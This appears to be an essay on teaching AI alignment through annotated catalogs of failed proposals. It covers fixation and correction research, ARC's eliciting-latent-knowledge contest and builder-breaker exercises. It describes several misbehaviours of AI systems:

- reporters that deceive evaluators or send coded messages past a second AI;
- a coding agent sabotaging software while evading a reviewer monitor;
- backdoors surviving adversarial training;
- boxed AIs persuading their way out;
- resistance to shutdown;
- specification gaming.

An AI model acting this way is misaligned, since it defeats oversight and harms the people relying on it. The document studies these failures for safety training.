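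Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan (2015), in *Fixation or inspiration?*, pooled 43 design studies and found that people who saw examples produced fewer categories of ideas, but their ideas were more novel. A single, uncommon example helped most. One unusual failure may therefore be a better starting point for someone about to write a proposal than a long list of familiar ones.

More recent work suggests that AI tools can make fixation worse. In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (2024), an experiment with 60 people, those who used an AI image generator fixated more on an initial example and produced fewer, less varied and less original ideas than those who worked without the generator. The task was visual and the generator is now old, so it is unclear whether trainees who develop research proposals with a current chatbot would have the same problem.

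### Showing people that they are stuck

Warnings about fixation have a mixed record, so Neroni and Crilly tried letting people experience fixation themselves in *Enhancing creativity by demonstrating individual vulnerability to fixation* (2020). One group had to measure out set volumes of liquid with three jars, A, B and C. The formula B − A − 2C solved five problems in a row. It also solved the next problem, but A + C was a simpler solution. For example, if the jars hold 15, 39 and 3 units, you can get 18 units with 39 − 15 − 6, but 15 + 3 is quicker. After this problem, the researchers showed participants the shortcut and explained why people miss it.

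A second group read about the same jar problems and passed a quiz on fixation, while a control group did arithmetic. Everyone then solved a series of word mazes. A long route worked in all of them, but a later maze also had a short route. On that maze, 72% of those who had experienced fixation still took the long route, compared with 94% of those who had read about it and 92% of the control group.

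Reading about the trap made no detectable difference, even though participants had to answer every quiz question correctly before moving on. But the researchers excluded 59 of the 168 people they recruited for not completing the activities properly, and a maze with one shortest route is very different from open research. The experiment is still a reason not to rely on a warning in a catalog's introduction. It also gives some support to a lesson in which trainees discover that their own plans for the diamond would reward the human simulator.

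Experience can also make people too cautious. *Researchers study concept of design fixation* (2015) describes a study by Nathan Crilly of designers at innovation consultancies. Failures were particularly prominent in experienced designers' minds, and this could lead them to stick to a few solutions known to work. The designers' best protection was reflecting on times they had been stuck before. This evidence comes from designers' own accounts, but counting copied features would miss the problem, because a trainee who has studied fifty failed proposals might copy none of them and still become afraid to suggest anything unusual.

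### Remembering the error as true

In 1994, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. Participants read early on that a closet held cans of oil paint and gas cylinders, and later that it had been empty. Many remembered the correction but still mentioned the paint or gas when asked what had caused the explosions or the smoke. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. It was weaker when the correction came with another explanation, such as evidence of arson.

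The effect is usually small. In 2020, Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that corrections did not quite eliminate the influence of false information (r = −0.05, or about 0.1 standard deviations). Corrections worked less well when the false claim came from a credible source, when people had heard it repeatedly, or when the correction came after a delay. All three could apply to a failed alignment proposal, because a respected researcher may have written it and colleagues may have discussed it for months before anyone found the counterexample.

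A refutation text is designed to prevent this problem. It states a mistake, says that it is wrong and supplies the right account. One on the diamond proposal might read:

> Rewarding a model for answers the evaluators judge true will not make it honest, though many people assume it will. When a fake diamond fools the evaluators, they reward the model for predicting what they believe and give it nothing for an honest answer.

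In 2022, Noah Schroeder and Aurelia Kucera pooled 44 comparisons involving 3,869 learners. People who read refutation texts learned more than people who studied in other ways, usually from an ordinary text (g = 0.41). A random reader of a refutation text would outscore a random member of the other group about 61% of the time. This is encouraging for catalogs because many of the ordinary texts gave the correct account without mentioning the mistake. But researchers choose mistakes that many readers already believe. Newcomers might well find the diamond proposal convincing, but a catalog also contains obscure plans that would never have occurred to them, and refuting those may help little.

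Some psychologists have feared that corrections could backfire and strengthen the beliefs they are meant to remove. In 2010, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that some conservatives who read a correction about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq became more convinced that Iraq had such weapons. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,100 people and reported in 2019 that none had triggered a backfire effect.

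Readers of a catalog may first hear of a mistake from the note that corrects it. If they later remember the mistake but forget the correction, the catalog will have spread the error. Ullrich Ecker and colleagues tested this in 2020 in three experiments with 1,718 people. After a week, people who had read corrections of unfamiliar false claims did not believe those claims more strongly than people who had never seen them. The results varied somewhat between experiments, but overall provided substantial evidence against a backfire effect.

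The right explanation is still hard to supply. Saying that the closet was empty doesn't explain the fire, so readers may go back to blaming the paint and gas. Notes on the diamond proposal have the same gap, although explaining why the plan looked good may partly fill it.

### Looking away from failure

To learn from a failure, people also have to pay attention to it. Lauren Eskreis-Winkler and Ayelet Fishbach tested whether they do in *Not Learning From Failure* (2019), which reports five studies with 1,674 participants. In one of them, as Eskreis-Winkler explains in *Oops!*, more than 300 telemarketers answered ten questions about customer service. The researchers told participants either that they had answered correctly or that they had not. Each question had only two possible answers, so both messages revealed the right one. Participants who were told they were wrong did worse on a later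 test.

Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach attribute people's weaker learning from their own failures to threatened egos, which lead them to tune out. When participants saw someone else's results instead of their own, they learned as much from failures as from successes. This is encouraging for a catalog of other people's mistakes, though it isn't evidence that failures teach better than successes.

*Commentary on Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019)* argues that the main task used in these studies can show a gap even if people learn equally from both kinds of feedback. Someone who has learned nothing may simply give an answer that fits their first one. That answer counts as correct if they were originally right and as incorrect if they were originally wrong. Suppose a share L of people learn the right answer from either kind of feedback, and the rest stay consistent with their first answer with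 probability c. The scores would be

after success: L + (1 − L)c

after failure: L + (1 − L)(1 − c)

If 40% of participants learn and the others stay consistent 70% of the time, the scores are 82% after success and 58% after failure, a gap of 24 points even though participants learned equally well from both. The commentary also reports an experiment that reproduced the effect without giving participants any feedback.

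In their *Reply to "A Tendency to Answer Consistently Can Generate Apparent Failures"*, the original researchers accept that consistency explains the gap in some tasks but argue that it doesn't explain the gap they found, because people who learn new information have no reason to stick with an initial hunch.

Further evidence hasn't clearly separated the two explanations. In 2022, Nina Keith and colleagues replicated the gap and found that it was smaller when feedback explicitly gave the correct answer. People may find a plain answer easier to face, but the smaller gap would also follow from the formulas, in which the gap shrinks as L rises. Even the result for other people's failures fits both explanations, since an observer has no answer of their own to stay consistent with.

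Whichever explanation is right, a catalog probably avoids this problem unless it includes the trainee's own proposals. It still faces another obstacle that Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach describe in their review *You Think Failure Is Hard?*: failures contain less direct information than successes, as in the earlier calculation about audits.

### Confident mistakes

Other memory research makes personal failure look more useful. In 2001, Brady Butterfield and Janet Metcalfe asked people general-knowledge questions, had them rate their confidence in each answer, and then told them the correct answers. On a later test, people were more likely to correct errors they had made with high confidence than errors they had been unsure about. Mera and colleagues describe this "hypercorrection effect" as well established. Researchers often attribute it to surprise, which makes people pay more attention to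 the correction.

This and the idea that people tune out after failure can both be true, because the experiments make different comparisons. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach compared wrong answers with right ones, while Butterfield and Metcalfe compared confident wrong answers with hesitant ones. People could learn less from their mistakes than from their successes, but still learn more from a mistake that surprises them than from one they half expected. Butterfield and Metcalfe also gave participants the correct answer outright, which Keith and colleagues found helpful.

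The corrections don't always last. In 2011, Andrew Butler and colleagues corrected people's errors on science questions and retested them a week later. People were still more likely to fix errors they had made confidently than other errors, but when a correction failed, they were also more likely to repeat their original answer if they had been confident in it. A trainee who was sure that evaluator approval would produce an honest model may need to hear the objection more than once.

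Surprise helps people learn, which is another reason to have readers commit to a judgment before they see each note. The note might not have to follow immediately. In one series of experiments that Mera and colleagues review, wrong guesses at trivia questions improved learning even when feedback came later, though guesses at word pairs that looked unrelated did not help when feedback was delayed. But all these questions had known answers, and it is unclear whether surprise would help as much when a note can only explain why a plan fails.

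### Inventing proposals and judging them

Design fixation is mainly a danger for people who have to invent proposals, because they need a wide range of ideas and a catalog can narrow it even if they copy nothing. They also have more failures of their own to face, so they would lose more by tuning out. Drafting several plans before reading the catalog should reduce fixation, but it may make them more likely to tune out if they then learn that every draft was flawed.

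Continued influence is probably a greater risk than fixation for someone who judges proposals, because they don't need to produce a wide range of solutions. A reviewer who remembers the plan to reward approved answers but forgets the fake diamond could approve the same mistake in a new proposal. The best-tested protection against this is a complete refutation with a clear explanation. Reviewers can also become fixated, as *Researchers study concept of design fixation* says physicians can when they make a diagnosis. A reviewer who has just learned about the human simulator might look for it in every proposal, dismissing sound ideas that resemble the diamond plan and missing other kinds of flaws.

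## Existing collections of failed alignment proposals

Alignment researchers have published several collections that could serve as catalogs of failures, although few were meant for teaching. *We Need a Consolidated List of Bad AI Alignment Solutions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asked for such a catalog. The writer thought that many people were reinventing rejected ideas and, more importantly, that people with new ideas weren't sharing them because they assumed somebody must have rejected them already.

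One reader replied that a list of bad or incomplete solutions could have "considerable didactic value". Another replied that listing many bad ideas is a different goal from explaining why particular ideas are bad. The Munich trials, in which unexplained errors did harm, give this distinction some support. Another commenter doubted that sharing more guesses would help at all, arguing that most bad ideas come from people who don't understand the problem well enough to know what a solution would look like.

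The thread did produce an annotated entry on the plan of keeping an AI in a "box" where it can affect the world only by talking to a human. The commenter gave three objections: the AI could talk the human into letting it out, the human would understand the consequences of their own actions less well than the AI would, and an AI without capabilities couldn't do the useful work that people built it for. The third objection would hold even if the box were safe, so a trainee who read only "boxing fails" wouldn't learn that the plan has problems with both safety and usefulness.

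### The contest on eliciting latent knowledge

The nearest thing to a full annotated catalog came from a prize contest. In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited anyone to propose ways to train a model to report what it knows, as in the diamond problem. ARC's *ELK prize results* counts 197 proposals. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

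A proposal could win a prize without solving the problem, as long as it survived every counterexample ARC knew of, all of which ARC had published. The plan to reward answers that evaluators judge true would not have qualified. ARC also meant the contest to teach people how it does research. It encouraged "dumb" questions, and it let people submit a broad idea together with a new counterexample that defeats every proposal of that kind, which was in effect a request for catalog entries.

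The results group the proposals into families according to the counterexample that defeats them.

### Answers that another AI can use

Many of the proposals concern a "reporter", which answers questions by reading the internal state of the model that predicts the video. An honest reporter is called a direct translator, and the dishonest kind to worry about is called a human simulator.

Suppose two situations produce the same video, but in one of them a thief has hacked the camera and taken the diamond. The human simulator gives the same answers both times, while the direct translator's answers differ. Some entrants therefore proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. A dishonest reporter can earn this reward by using the predictor's internal state as a source of randomness to pick a story that fits the video. Its answers then vary a lot but have nothing to do with what happened.

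The fix was to reward variation only if it is useful. A second AI has to use the reporter's answers for some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state, and the reporter gets more reward when the second AI does well. A second AI with limited computing power should have difficulty using random answers.

Unfortunately, the reporter can now send messages in code. Imagine 20 yes/no questions that the reporter can answer and people can't, where the true answer to each is "yes" 90% of the time. The information in one honest answer is at most

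−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

where one bit is what a fair coin toss tells you. Twenty honest answers therefore carry at most about 9.4 bits. A reporter that ignores the truth and uses "yes" and "no" as a code can send 20 bits, enough to pick out one of about a million messages. The second AI does better with the code, so training favors the dishonest reporter. Small changes in wording could carry still more.

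Entrants tried to block these codes. Some removed differences in wording or allowed only a few answers, and others required the answers to be consistent with each other, so the reporter couldn't make up each one separately. A dishonest reporter would then have to hide its message in its choice of a whole story. If people think someone may have tampered with the camera, many stories with different thieves and methods fit the same video, and choosing one of 1,024 equally plausible stories sends 10 bits.

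ARC isn't sure that a reporter could efficiently find a coherent story that spells out a particular message, because this might take more computation than translating. ARC considers the counterexample a substantial extra assumption about how badly things could go, so it gave prizes to proposals that fail only if that assumption holds.

| Proposal | How a dishonest reporter gets around it | Award for the best entries |
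|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary | Picks a random story that fits the video | Honorable mention |
| Reward answers that help a second AI | Sends a code in its wording or in answers that people can't check | Honorable mention |
| The same, but limit wording and require consistency | Sends a code in its choice of story | Prize |

For a teacher, this sequence partly makes up for the missing solution. Each proposal survives the objection that defeated the one before it, so a trainee can see what each repair achieved. The awards also record how much someone has to assume to defeat each plan, which the single label "failed" would not show.

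### Answers that change smoothly

In another family of scenarios, a thief raises a screen in front of the camera that shows a film of the room with the diamond still in it. The screen takes a second to go up on the first attempt, half a second on the next, and so on, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames and an onlooker sees nothing. An honest reporter would describe the ninth and tenth attempts almost identically, but the human simulator would report the diamond missing on the ninth and safe on the tenth. So perhaps training should penalize a reporter whose answers change sharply when the world has barely changed.

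Nobody can directly measure how much the world has changed, so the penalty has to depend on a proxy, the simplest being how much the predictor's internal state has changed. The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a predictor that stores its picture of the world as sentences. "The diamond is on the pedestal" and "The diamond is not on the pedestal" differ by one word, yet an honest reporter has to reverse its answer. A human simulator that sees the same video in both cases gives the same answer, so the penalty falls on the honest reporter.

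Making the predictor represent the world more smoothly may not fix the problem, because the world can change abruptly. For example, a slight increase in a ball's momentum may carry it over a hill, leaving it somewhere very different a few seconds later. ARC had found no definition of smoothness that reliably favors the honest reporter, though it didn't prove that none exists.

This family would probably make a better first lesson than the one about codes. The two sentences expose the assumption that a small change inside the model means a small change in the world, and a beginner can check them without mathematics.

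### Why so many entries were alike

Several entries contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered. ARC wrote that it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge. It sorted about 90% of the submissions into some 16 families, or roughly 11 proposals per family. This supports the LessWrong writer's complaint about reinvention. It also makes a catalog look more feasible, since one good note can address many proposals.

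The entrants may have converged because the problem has only a few natural lines of attack, but they had also read the same material. Christiano and colleagues had framed the problem in a particular way and worked through sample strategies, and the contest rules then listed the counterexamples to beat. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' experiment, students who saw an example bicycle mostly thought of more bicycles. The examples may have had a similar effect here, but we can't tell because no group of entrants worked from the problem alone. If the examples did cause the convergence, a catalog arranged by family could steer the next trainees toward the same families.

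The summary also replaces most of the original entries with ARC's own cleaned-up versions. These are quicker to read, but they leave out the rougher mistakes newcomers made, and the classroom experiments suggest other newcomers would find those mistakes useful.

### Where this research stands in 2026

No one has solved the original problem, eliciting latent knowledge. In 2026 Anthropic still gave it as an example of an alignment task that is hard to supervise, and theorems by Friedl and colleagues rule out some general guarantees.

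ARC now works on a different approach. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who came back as executive director in 2026, describes trying to explain mechanically why a neural network behaves as it does and using the explanation to predict its behavior in new situations. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI becomes broadly superhuman. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the hope of estimating how often a model would do something catastrophic without observing a catastrophe, and then training the model until the estimate is acceptably low.

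A counterexample from the contest still matters to this plan. Some entrants had wanted to detect human simulators by their resemblance to a model that predicts people. ARC answered that training might produce a simulator too scrambled for anyone to recognize, and pointed to indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic idea for hiding how a program works. ARC now wants to watch a network's structure form during training because the finished network might be scrambled in the same way, and inspecting it might reveal nothing. This recorded failure seems to have helped experts design something new, and education research offers less evidence for that benefit than for any other. It is only one case, though, and ARC might have seen the difficulty anyway.

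Christiano is less hopeful about learning from failures in deployed systems. Seeing how current methods break down could in principle suggest fixes, but he isn't confident that it will. A model that hacks a company to earn reward and one that tries to take over a government may be doing the same thing at different scales. If so, a tenth example of a familiar failure would add little to a catalog, even if it is dramatic.

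The Alignment Research Center has launched another contest, the White-Box Estimation Challenge, for better algorithms to estimate the behavior of networks with random weights. Organizers can check an estimate against a measurement, so this contest depends much less on judges' opinions of an argument.

### Other ways to write an entry

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, puts the same four questions to every plan:

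- **Outer alignment.** Would people like a model that really pursued the training objective?
- **Inner alignment.** Would training produce a model that pursues it?
- **Training competitiveness.** Could a developer with a reasonable lead afford the training without losing that lead?
- **Performance competitiveness.** Would the finished system be able to do what people want from advanced AI?

One plan is to train AI agents in an environment that rewards honesty and cooperation, and then inspect them for deception. An objection under outer alignment is that the agents might learn to cooperate with each other but not with people. Hubinger ordered the entries for teaching, and mostly weighs considerations without ruling plans out. Catalogs of failures could encourage readers to judge a plan only by whether it survives counterexamples, and the last two questions also guard against this. Doing nothing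 would survive every counterexample about dishonest models, but Hubinger rejects it because it leaves the world no safer. Hubinger warns that the overview presents his own versions of the plans, which their inventors might not endorse.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects difficulties instead of proposals. One is that developers can safely train a system only while it is too weak to be dangerous, so its good behavior has to carry over to far more dangerous conditions. Yudkowsky thinks this is enough to rule out many naive proposals. A difficulty of this kind applies even to plans nobody has thought of yet, which would help a reviewer. But readers have to work out for themselves how it applies, and the list assumes they already know the basic arguments, so it would be a hard place for a beginner to start.

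*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven techniques with seven conditions that might make them fail, such as AI systems colluding or learning to deceive early in training. The comparison shows which weaknesses the techniques share, which matters to anyone who plans to combine them. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if they all failed under the same conditions. Dung and Mai conclude that the techniques that take the fewest resources to apply, including training on human ratings, share almost all their failure modes.

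The broadest collection is *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey of research agendas. It is partly meant to show new researchers their options and the "standing critiques" of each. The team spent only about two hours on each entry, and the review's *Methodology* notes that technical critiques are somewhat rare. Some good ones may be buried in comment threads. For example, a reply to one comment under *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* called the comment probably the best critique of that agenda so far.

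| Collection | Subject of one entry | What it tells the reader about failure |
|---|---|---|
| *We Need a Consolidated List of Bad AI Alignment Solutions* | An idea | A few reasons, if a commenter supplies them |
| Alignment Research Center | A family of proposals | The counterexample, and often repairs and what defeats those |
| Hubinger | A complete plan | Possible weaknesses under four headings |
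| MIRI | A difficulty | Why it could defeat many plans |
| Dung and Mai | A technique | Which of seven conditions might make it fail, with brief reasons |
| *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* | A research agenda | Critiques, where the team found any |

ARC's collection comes closest to elaborated feedback because it regularly describes a mistake and then the attempts to repair it. Nobody appears to have tested any of these formats on learners.

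### How far to trust the verdicts

Most verdicts on alignment proposals rest on argument, and the people who give them often say how unsure they are. The Alignment Research Center said it made many fuzzy judgment calls in its contest and used slightly different standards in the two halves. It expected it had made plenty of mistakes, and warned that missing a prize wasn't a consistent sign of a proposal's value.

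Dung and Mai call their analysis highly exploratory, and it isn't always consistent. One technique they analyze is iterated amplification, in which a person splits a hard task into parts for AIs to solve and then trains a stronger AI on the result. In their table, they mark it as free of problems with deception and collusion, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both. A trainee who studied only the table would get a wrong, or at least incomplete, idea of their view.

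Readers may even need to check that a listed objection exists. A commenter on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* pointed out that a critique listed against one agenda didn't seem to exist, and that its link looked like a placeholder written by a language model. The review's team had asked 50 researchers to look over the draft.

Experts also disagree about methods in everyday use. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano guesses that existing methods for alignment and control have a 20–30% chance of breaking down before AI is broadly superhuman. A commenter objected that most of what people call alignment techniques is ordinary reinforcement learning, and saw little progress in the research Christiano had in mind. Yudkowsky is much more pessimistic than Christiano. Anyone who cataloged training on human ratings as a failed proposal would have to say by whose standard it failed, and for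 how capable a system.

Some ideas do better in practice than their verdicts suggest. One family of proposals in the contest involved training a model on judgments from a series of increasingly careful evaluators, labelling each judgment by its level, and then asking for answers at a higher level. ARC set these proposals aside, arguing that the model would probably learn how its training data was produced and behave badly when asked for a level that the process could never have produced. In 2026, Harris and colleagues tried something similar by telling a model how suggestible each evaluator was, and partly succeeded. Their experiment doesn't answer ARC's objection, because it used one-digit sums that anyone can check, but it does suggest that an idea with an unanswered counterexample can be worth trying.

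Simple ways of reading a model's internal state have also done better than the worst case would predict. ARC's counterexamples allow an honest translation to be arbitrarily complex. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) describes a 2023 test by Alex Mallen and colleagues on "quirky" models, trained to make systematic errors in certain contexts, such as when the name "Bob" appeared. Linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the numbers inside a model and are about as simple as a reporter can be, could recover correct answers even when the models' outputs were wrong, as *Split Personality Training* (2026) also notes. This result is compatible with ARC's verdict, because ARC had said only that its hard cases might never come up. A catalog that shortened the verdict to "simple reporters don't work" would be wrong about these models.

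Accepted ideas can also fall short. Hubinger included adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs chosen to make it misbehave, in several of the eleven plans. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues tested it on models with a planted "backdoor", a bad behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. Dung and Mai report that adversarial training and the other standard methods together were not enough to remove it. This result supports the doubt Hubinger expressed in the 2020 overview that checks on a finished model would catch one that was actively deceiving its inspectors.

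A more recent disappointment concerns sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* includes a Google DeepMind team's report of negative results on practical tasks and its decision to give the tools lower priority. Other researchers continued this line of work, and the review lists 44 outputs on it in a year, compared with nine on extracting latent knowledge. MATS, a program that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, describes an experiment in which sparse autoencoders consistently helped an auditor find secrets that models had been trained to keep. However, they helped less than writing the first words of the model's answer and letting it continue, which requires no access to the model's internals.

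Verdicts can also go out of date. In 2025, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* described a technical problem called capacity allocation as extremely hard and crucial for explaining anything interesting about a network. About a year later, a reply said that ARC's plan had become more concrete and no longer seemed to need a solution to it. Nobody had answered the objection, but ARC had changed the plan it applied to. If a catalog listed the objection without a date, trainees would learn to attack an approach that ARC no longer used.

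## How alignment training uses proposing and breaking exercises

Collections of failures show trainees where other people's plans went wrong. In a builder-breaker exercise, trainees propose a plan, look for a counterexample, repair the plan and attack it again. Scientists usually develop judgment by trying things and seeing what works, but nobody can yet test plans for controlling far more capable AIs on the AIs themselves, so trainees have to imagine how those plans would fail.

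### How the exercise works

Paul Christiano's *My research methodology* (2021) describes alternating between proposing a plausible training method and thinking of a plausible story in which it produces a model that strategically deceives people and resists correction. One such story is enough to reject the method, as it was for the diamond proposal, partly because thinking of a story is often quicker than finding out how a method behaves in practice.

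Researchers also need to check the failure stories. One of Christiano's examples is a plan to train only models that people can understand. In the first failure story, the AI predicts the world by simulating it atom by atom, and people can't learn what they want to know from the simulation. Christiano then noticed that such a simulation was impossible, because it would have to include the computer running it. A less detailed model that was still alien to people caused the same problem, so anyone who had stopped at the first story would have been right to object to the plan, but for a bad reason.

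In a version for newcomers, the builder writes down a rough plan for avoiding an AI catastrophe, and the breaker adds detail until a flaw appears. One plan is to build an "oracle", an AI that makes predictions but takes no actions. The breaker points out that six months later a rival company might release an AI that does act, and the oracle would not prevent this. The builder then proposes asking the oracle which research programs would end badly and how to persuade people to stop them. Trainees rely on their own understanding rather than on what experts think. A breaker who gets stuck can imagine how a clever person would escape the plan, and then how someone with ten copies of themselves would do it.

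Abram Demski's *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* treats the two players as partners. The breaker helps them avoid accepting a bad plan, and the builder helps them avoid dropping a good one. A breaker can show either that an assumption is implausible or that the plan could fail even if every assumption holds. The best counterexamples defeat many similar plans at once. Demski takes a fiddly technical objection as a good sign for the plan, because a breaker who saw a more basic flaw should have raised that instead.

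Christiano counts even improbable failures against a plan, but Demski also allows plans that only claim to be likely to work. Suppose a plan succeeds if at least one of ten coins lands heads. All ten land tails about once in 1,000 tries, which may be too often if failure means a catastrophe. With billions of coins, all tails is so unlikely that the builder can ignore it.

Demski also suggests counting how many assumptions could be false before every argument for a plan fails. For example, if three independent assumptions are each 90% likely to be true, an argument that needs two particular ones holds 81% of the time. If any two are enough, the plan holds 97% of the time (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1). In practice, assumptions often fail together, so the gain would be smaller.

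### A round with a new plan

The plan in this round is invented. A company lets an AI agent write its software and worries that the agent might sabotage it. The builder proposes having a second AI review every change. Engineers secretly plant flaws in some changes, and the reviewer earns a reward for each planted flaw it catches.

The breaker notices that people write the planted flaws and the agent writes everything else, so a reviewer could do well just by learning to recognize human code. If 1,000 changes include 20 with planted flaws and 5 with real sabotage, a reviewer who flags only human code could catch all 20 planted flaws and still miss all 5 cases of sabotage.

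| What the reviewer looks for | Planted flaws caught | Real sabotage caught |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful code | 16 of 20 | 4 of 5 |
| Code written by a person | 20 of 20 | 0 of 5 |

The company can reward only the catches in the middle column because it doesn't know about the real sabotage, so training favors the useless reviewer.

The builder tries to fix this by having a copy of the agent write the planted flaws, so that the reviewer can't recognize them by their style. But if the agent acts to make its sabotage succeed, the copy may do the same by planting only clumsy flaws. The reviewer would then learn to catch those and still miss subtle ones.

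So the builder also proposes rewarding the copy for every flaw the reviewer misses, which discourages clumsy flaws. The breaker objects that the company is now training a skilled saboteur. The builder answers that the company only has to deploy the original agent, not the copy.

In a last attack, the breaker suggests that the agent might use a trick the copy never tried, such as spreading one flaw across several harmless-looking changes. The builder can't disprove this by argument but can propose a test. The company could train several saboteurs by different methods, keep one saboteur's flaws out of the reviewer's training, and see how many of those flaws the reviewer catches. A bad score would rule out the plan with little effort, though a good score wouldn't prove that the reviewer could catch the real agent.

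The first flaw in this plan is that "planted" and "harmful" can differ, just as "judged true" and "true" could in the diamond proposal. A trainee who spots this has applied the lesson to a case with no vault or camera, which is what a catalog's author would hope for.

### A shared tree of plans and objections

In the summer of 2022, John Wentworth ran a group version of the exercise at MATS, the mentoring program. His *MATS Models* describes how about 15 people wrote plans, objections, repairs and further objections into one shared document. Once this tree of plans and objections becomes too large to manage, players look for problems that recur on many branches. Many participants complained that the document was already unmanageable.

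Wentworth believes that most newcomers waste years on dead ends or minor problems, and he hoped the tree would show them the central problems sooner. His evidence is that Christiano spent years on other approaches, then reached one central problem, matching the concepts inside an AI to human concepts, within months of adopting the builder-breaker method. This is one expert's history, and those earlier years may have prepared him to see the problem. Participants said they got a lot out of Wentworth's workshops, but he didn't know whether the skills would last.

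*Alignment Game Tree*, a filled-in tree of this kind, shows what the exercise produces. In one branch, an AI gets only five minutes for each task, which limits the harm it can do. An objection is that it could hand the task to another five-minute AI, and so on. One repair is to make the AI truly value finishing in five minutes, but specifying that may be as hard as the original problem. With a little editing, this branch would make a decent catalog entry.

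Other branches are much less detailed. One plan consists only of the phrase "Energy/effort penalty", and the only note beneath it is a question about how to operationalize it. Several objections begin "How do we know" without describing a case where the plan goes wrong, and a breaker could ask such questions about almost any plan. Trainees with only this document would learn which plans somebody doubted, but often not why.

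### What current programs ask trainees to do

Google DeepMind's *A short course on AGI safety from the GDM Alignment team* (2025) consists of 75 minutes of talks and exercises. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most mental tasks. In the first exercise, trainees invent an example of an AI whose faulty goal leads it to a dangerous intermediate aim, such as avoiding being switched off. One reader suggested a chess tutor whose goal is to play as many moves as possible. It drags out its games and confuses the student, while allowing just enough progress that the student doesn't quit.

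The second exercise is a quiz. Shah and Krakovna, in *AGI safety course workbook*, sort AI failures using two questions.

| Type of failure | Was the training data incorrect? | Does the AI act competently toward a goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Yes | Yes |
| Goal misgeneralization | No | Yes |
| Capability misgeneralization | No | No |

Trainees then classify four cases. In one, a program playing the video game Qbert lures an enemy off a cliff, earns enough points for an extra life, and repeats this forever. This is specification gaming because the scoring rewarded the wrong thing and the program pursued it skillfully. In another, the language model InstructGPT explains how to break into a neighbor's house. The right label depends on whether its training rewarded answers like that, and trainees can choose "it depends".

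These labels are easier to check than the bias labels on which physicians disagreed, because each follows from two fairly concrete questions. But every case in the quiz is a failure, so trainees never have to tell a failure from a success. They also learn what the AI did before they diagnose the failure, whereas a reviewer has to predict it from the plan. Google DeepMind allows three minutes for each exercise, which is enough for an introduction but not for much practice.

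BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, a free 30-hour online course, relies mostly on reading, writing and discussion in groups of about eight. Some of this is criticism, such as a reading in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2* on the problems with training models with human ratings. *Does Safe AI mean nothing bad can ever happen?*, written by one discussion group, describes a debate on whether methods for interpreting a model's internals will lead to safe AI. Afterward, the group wrote up six arguments that these methods would not be enough on their own. The outline in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1* ends with trainees writing a one-page plan.

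Graduates can then join BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint*, where they spend 25 hours extending a paper or improving research code and publish the result. Past participants have reproduced published findings and fixed problems in open-source tools.

ARENA, a five-week course in London, teaches the machine learning skills that safety research requires. Its trainees mostly reproduce successful work. According to *How ARENA course material gets made*, the course's designers start from something concrete, such as a paper, replicate it, and turn the replication into exercises. Trainees finish with a one-week project that builds on this material.

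ARENA has recently added some exercises based on failures. *New ARENA material* (2026), by ARENA's founder, Callum McDougall, describes one built around a failed experiment in steering, which means changing a model's behavior by altering its internal activity. Trainees have to find out what went wrong inside the model and why. This exercise fully qualifies as an erroneous example, and the failure comes from real research. Other exercises use well-known demonstrations of alarming behavior, such as a model resisting shutdown, and have trainees test whether there is a harmless explanation, such as the model being confused.

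*Applying to MATS* describes a 12-week program in 2026 in which most fellows work on an independent research project, typically scoped with a mentor. Past fellows have written a proposal or research plan and later presented a poster. A mentor may well attack the plan as a breaker would, but how often this happens probably varies by mentor.

| Program | Reproducing successful work | Criticizing | Making something new |
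|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's course | Little or none | Classifying four failures | Inventing an example of a failure |
| BlueDot Impact's course | Little | Readings on limits, and a debate | A one-page plan |
| BlueDot Impact's sprint | Often the starting point | Feedback at weekly meetings | A small extension or tool |
| ARENA | Most of the course | A few exercises on failed or doubtful results | A one-week project |
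| MATS | Depends on the project | Depends on the mentor | Most of the program |

None of these programs appears to make builder-breaker rounds a main activity. ARENA may have the most obvious use for annotated failures. After the 2026 summer course, some participants wanted clearer guidance on what separates a strong test of a language model from a weak one. A few annotated pairs of tests that differ in one important feature could provide it.

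### What the programs measure

ARENA surveyed its 26 summer participants before and after the course. They rated their own skills out of ten and estimated how long it would have taken them to learn each week's material alone.

| Week's topic | Rating before | Rating after | Estimated weeks to learn it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting models' internals | 3.7 | 6.4 | 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.3 |
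| Testing language models | 3.7 | 7.3 | 1.3 |

Confidence ratings rose most in the week that participants thought had saved them the least time, so a rise in confidence is a poor guide to what a course adds. Enjoyment is also a poor guide. It averaged 9.7 out of 10 for ARENA's winter group and 8.8 for the summer group, whose complaints included hot bedrooms during a heatwave and a 40-minute commute.

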